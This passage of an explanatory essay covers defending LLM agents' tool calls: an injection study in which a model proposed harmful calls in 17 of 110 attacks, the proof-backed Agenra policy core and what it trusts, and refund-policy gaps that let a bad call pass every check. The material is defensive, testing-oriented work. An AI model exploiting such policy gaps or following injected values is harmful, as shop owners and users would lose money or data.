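The study also shows how a test can pass without exercising the check. The researchers discarded an early pilot because a fault in their test program kept the planted value from reaching the model in almost every case. In the final live run, none of 110 attacks succeeded, but the model proposed the harmful call in only 17 of them. IntentFlow blocked all 17, and the other 93 did not test it. A team testing its own check should count how many harmful calls reached it.

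A similar mistake at the shop would be an $80 refund on the wrong order, using an order number the model found in an old email thread. If the order belongs to the right shop, the refund passes every rule, and all 36 cases pass too. The simplest protection is to show the clerk the order before the refund runs, or to have the clerk pick the order from a menu.

### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

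Agenra is a policy language whose core checks each tool call and has machine-checked proofs. In the main example in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent may send the public parts of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. The core checks that the text came from the operation that removes the private parts, that the recipient is the address from a designated directory lookup, and that the agent hasn't used its one attempt.

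The proofs, written in Lean, cover the functions that actually run, but each guarantee has conditions:

| What the proofs establish | What must also hold |
|---|---|
| An argument came from the operation that the rule requires | The application has declared every input to each operation, and the operations do what they claim |
| Each call stays within its quotas | Every call goes through the core, one at a time |
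| The core uses up an approval before the tool runs | Only a trusted component can issue approvals |
| A certified change to the permissions keeps every workflow that worked before | Outside services give the same results under both versions |

The change in the last row raises the limit on sending from one to two. This keeps every old workflow but also lets the agent send the report twice, so the row doesn't show that the change is safe. After changing its own rules, a team should test that good calls still succeed and, separately, that bad ones still fail.

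The Python code around the core translates the policy, converts the agent's references to stored values into the core's identifiers, passes data back and forth as JSON, and runs the tool. Shivakumar and colleagues list all of this as trusted, along with Lean's compiler and runtime, and state that none of their proofs verifies the complete integration. They also say their theorem about private data isn't a non-interference theorem, because it doesn't cover timing, undeclared reads, or faulty code for removing private details.

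A name collision would most likely occur in this surrounding code. If the shop called a proved core from a Python function that copied the model's `role` into the user's role, the core would correctly apply its rule to a false value. The 36 cases test that function, so they remain useful even if somebody has proved the rest.

Other proved software has followed the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million automated test runs on a compression library with Lean proofs. The runs found no memory faults in the library's own code, but they did find a crash in its archive reader, which nobody had proved correct, and a memory fault in the Lean runtime.

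The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it accept a false proof. Agenra's proofs use version 4.19. A proof not written to exploit such a bug probably wouldn't depend on it by accident, but rechecking the proof with a patched version is an easy precaution.

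### Rules that nobody wrote

No check can enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Agenra's first policy for the report required the outgoing text to be public but did not require it to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls from their trials with live models, that policy allowed five that sent unrelated public text to Alice. Their simpler, handwritten guard blocked all five. They then added the missing rule, and the new policy blocked the five calls while still allowing all six legitimate ways of delivering the report. It needs one more rule to stop an agent from running the approved operation on an attacker's text and sending the result.

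The shop's refund rule has a similar gap. It never compares the refund with what the customer paid, so it allows a $90 refund on a $20 order. The shop would lose $70 even if separate namespaces, closed schemas and signed capability tokens all worked as designed.

Software can help find some of these gaps. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes automated reasoning that flags policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It could probably catch a rule that allows every refund, but it can't flag a rule for allowing refunds above the price unless someone has written down that limit.

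People also disagree about what a written policy means. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a tool that turns policy documents into checks, measured how often an unprotected agent broke a policy when it changed data. The rate depended on the reading of a clause about asking for confirmation, and was 36.8% under the more permissive reading. *NOMOS* argues that writing the checks by hand moves the bottleneck from the model to the person who writes the policy.

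In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets them. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. For the shop, the first stage could be an hour in which the staff who handle refunds list the ones that should never happen, without looking at the existing rule. A developer can then turn each one into a test.
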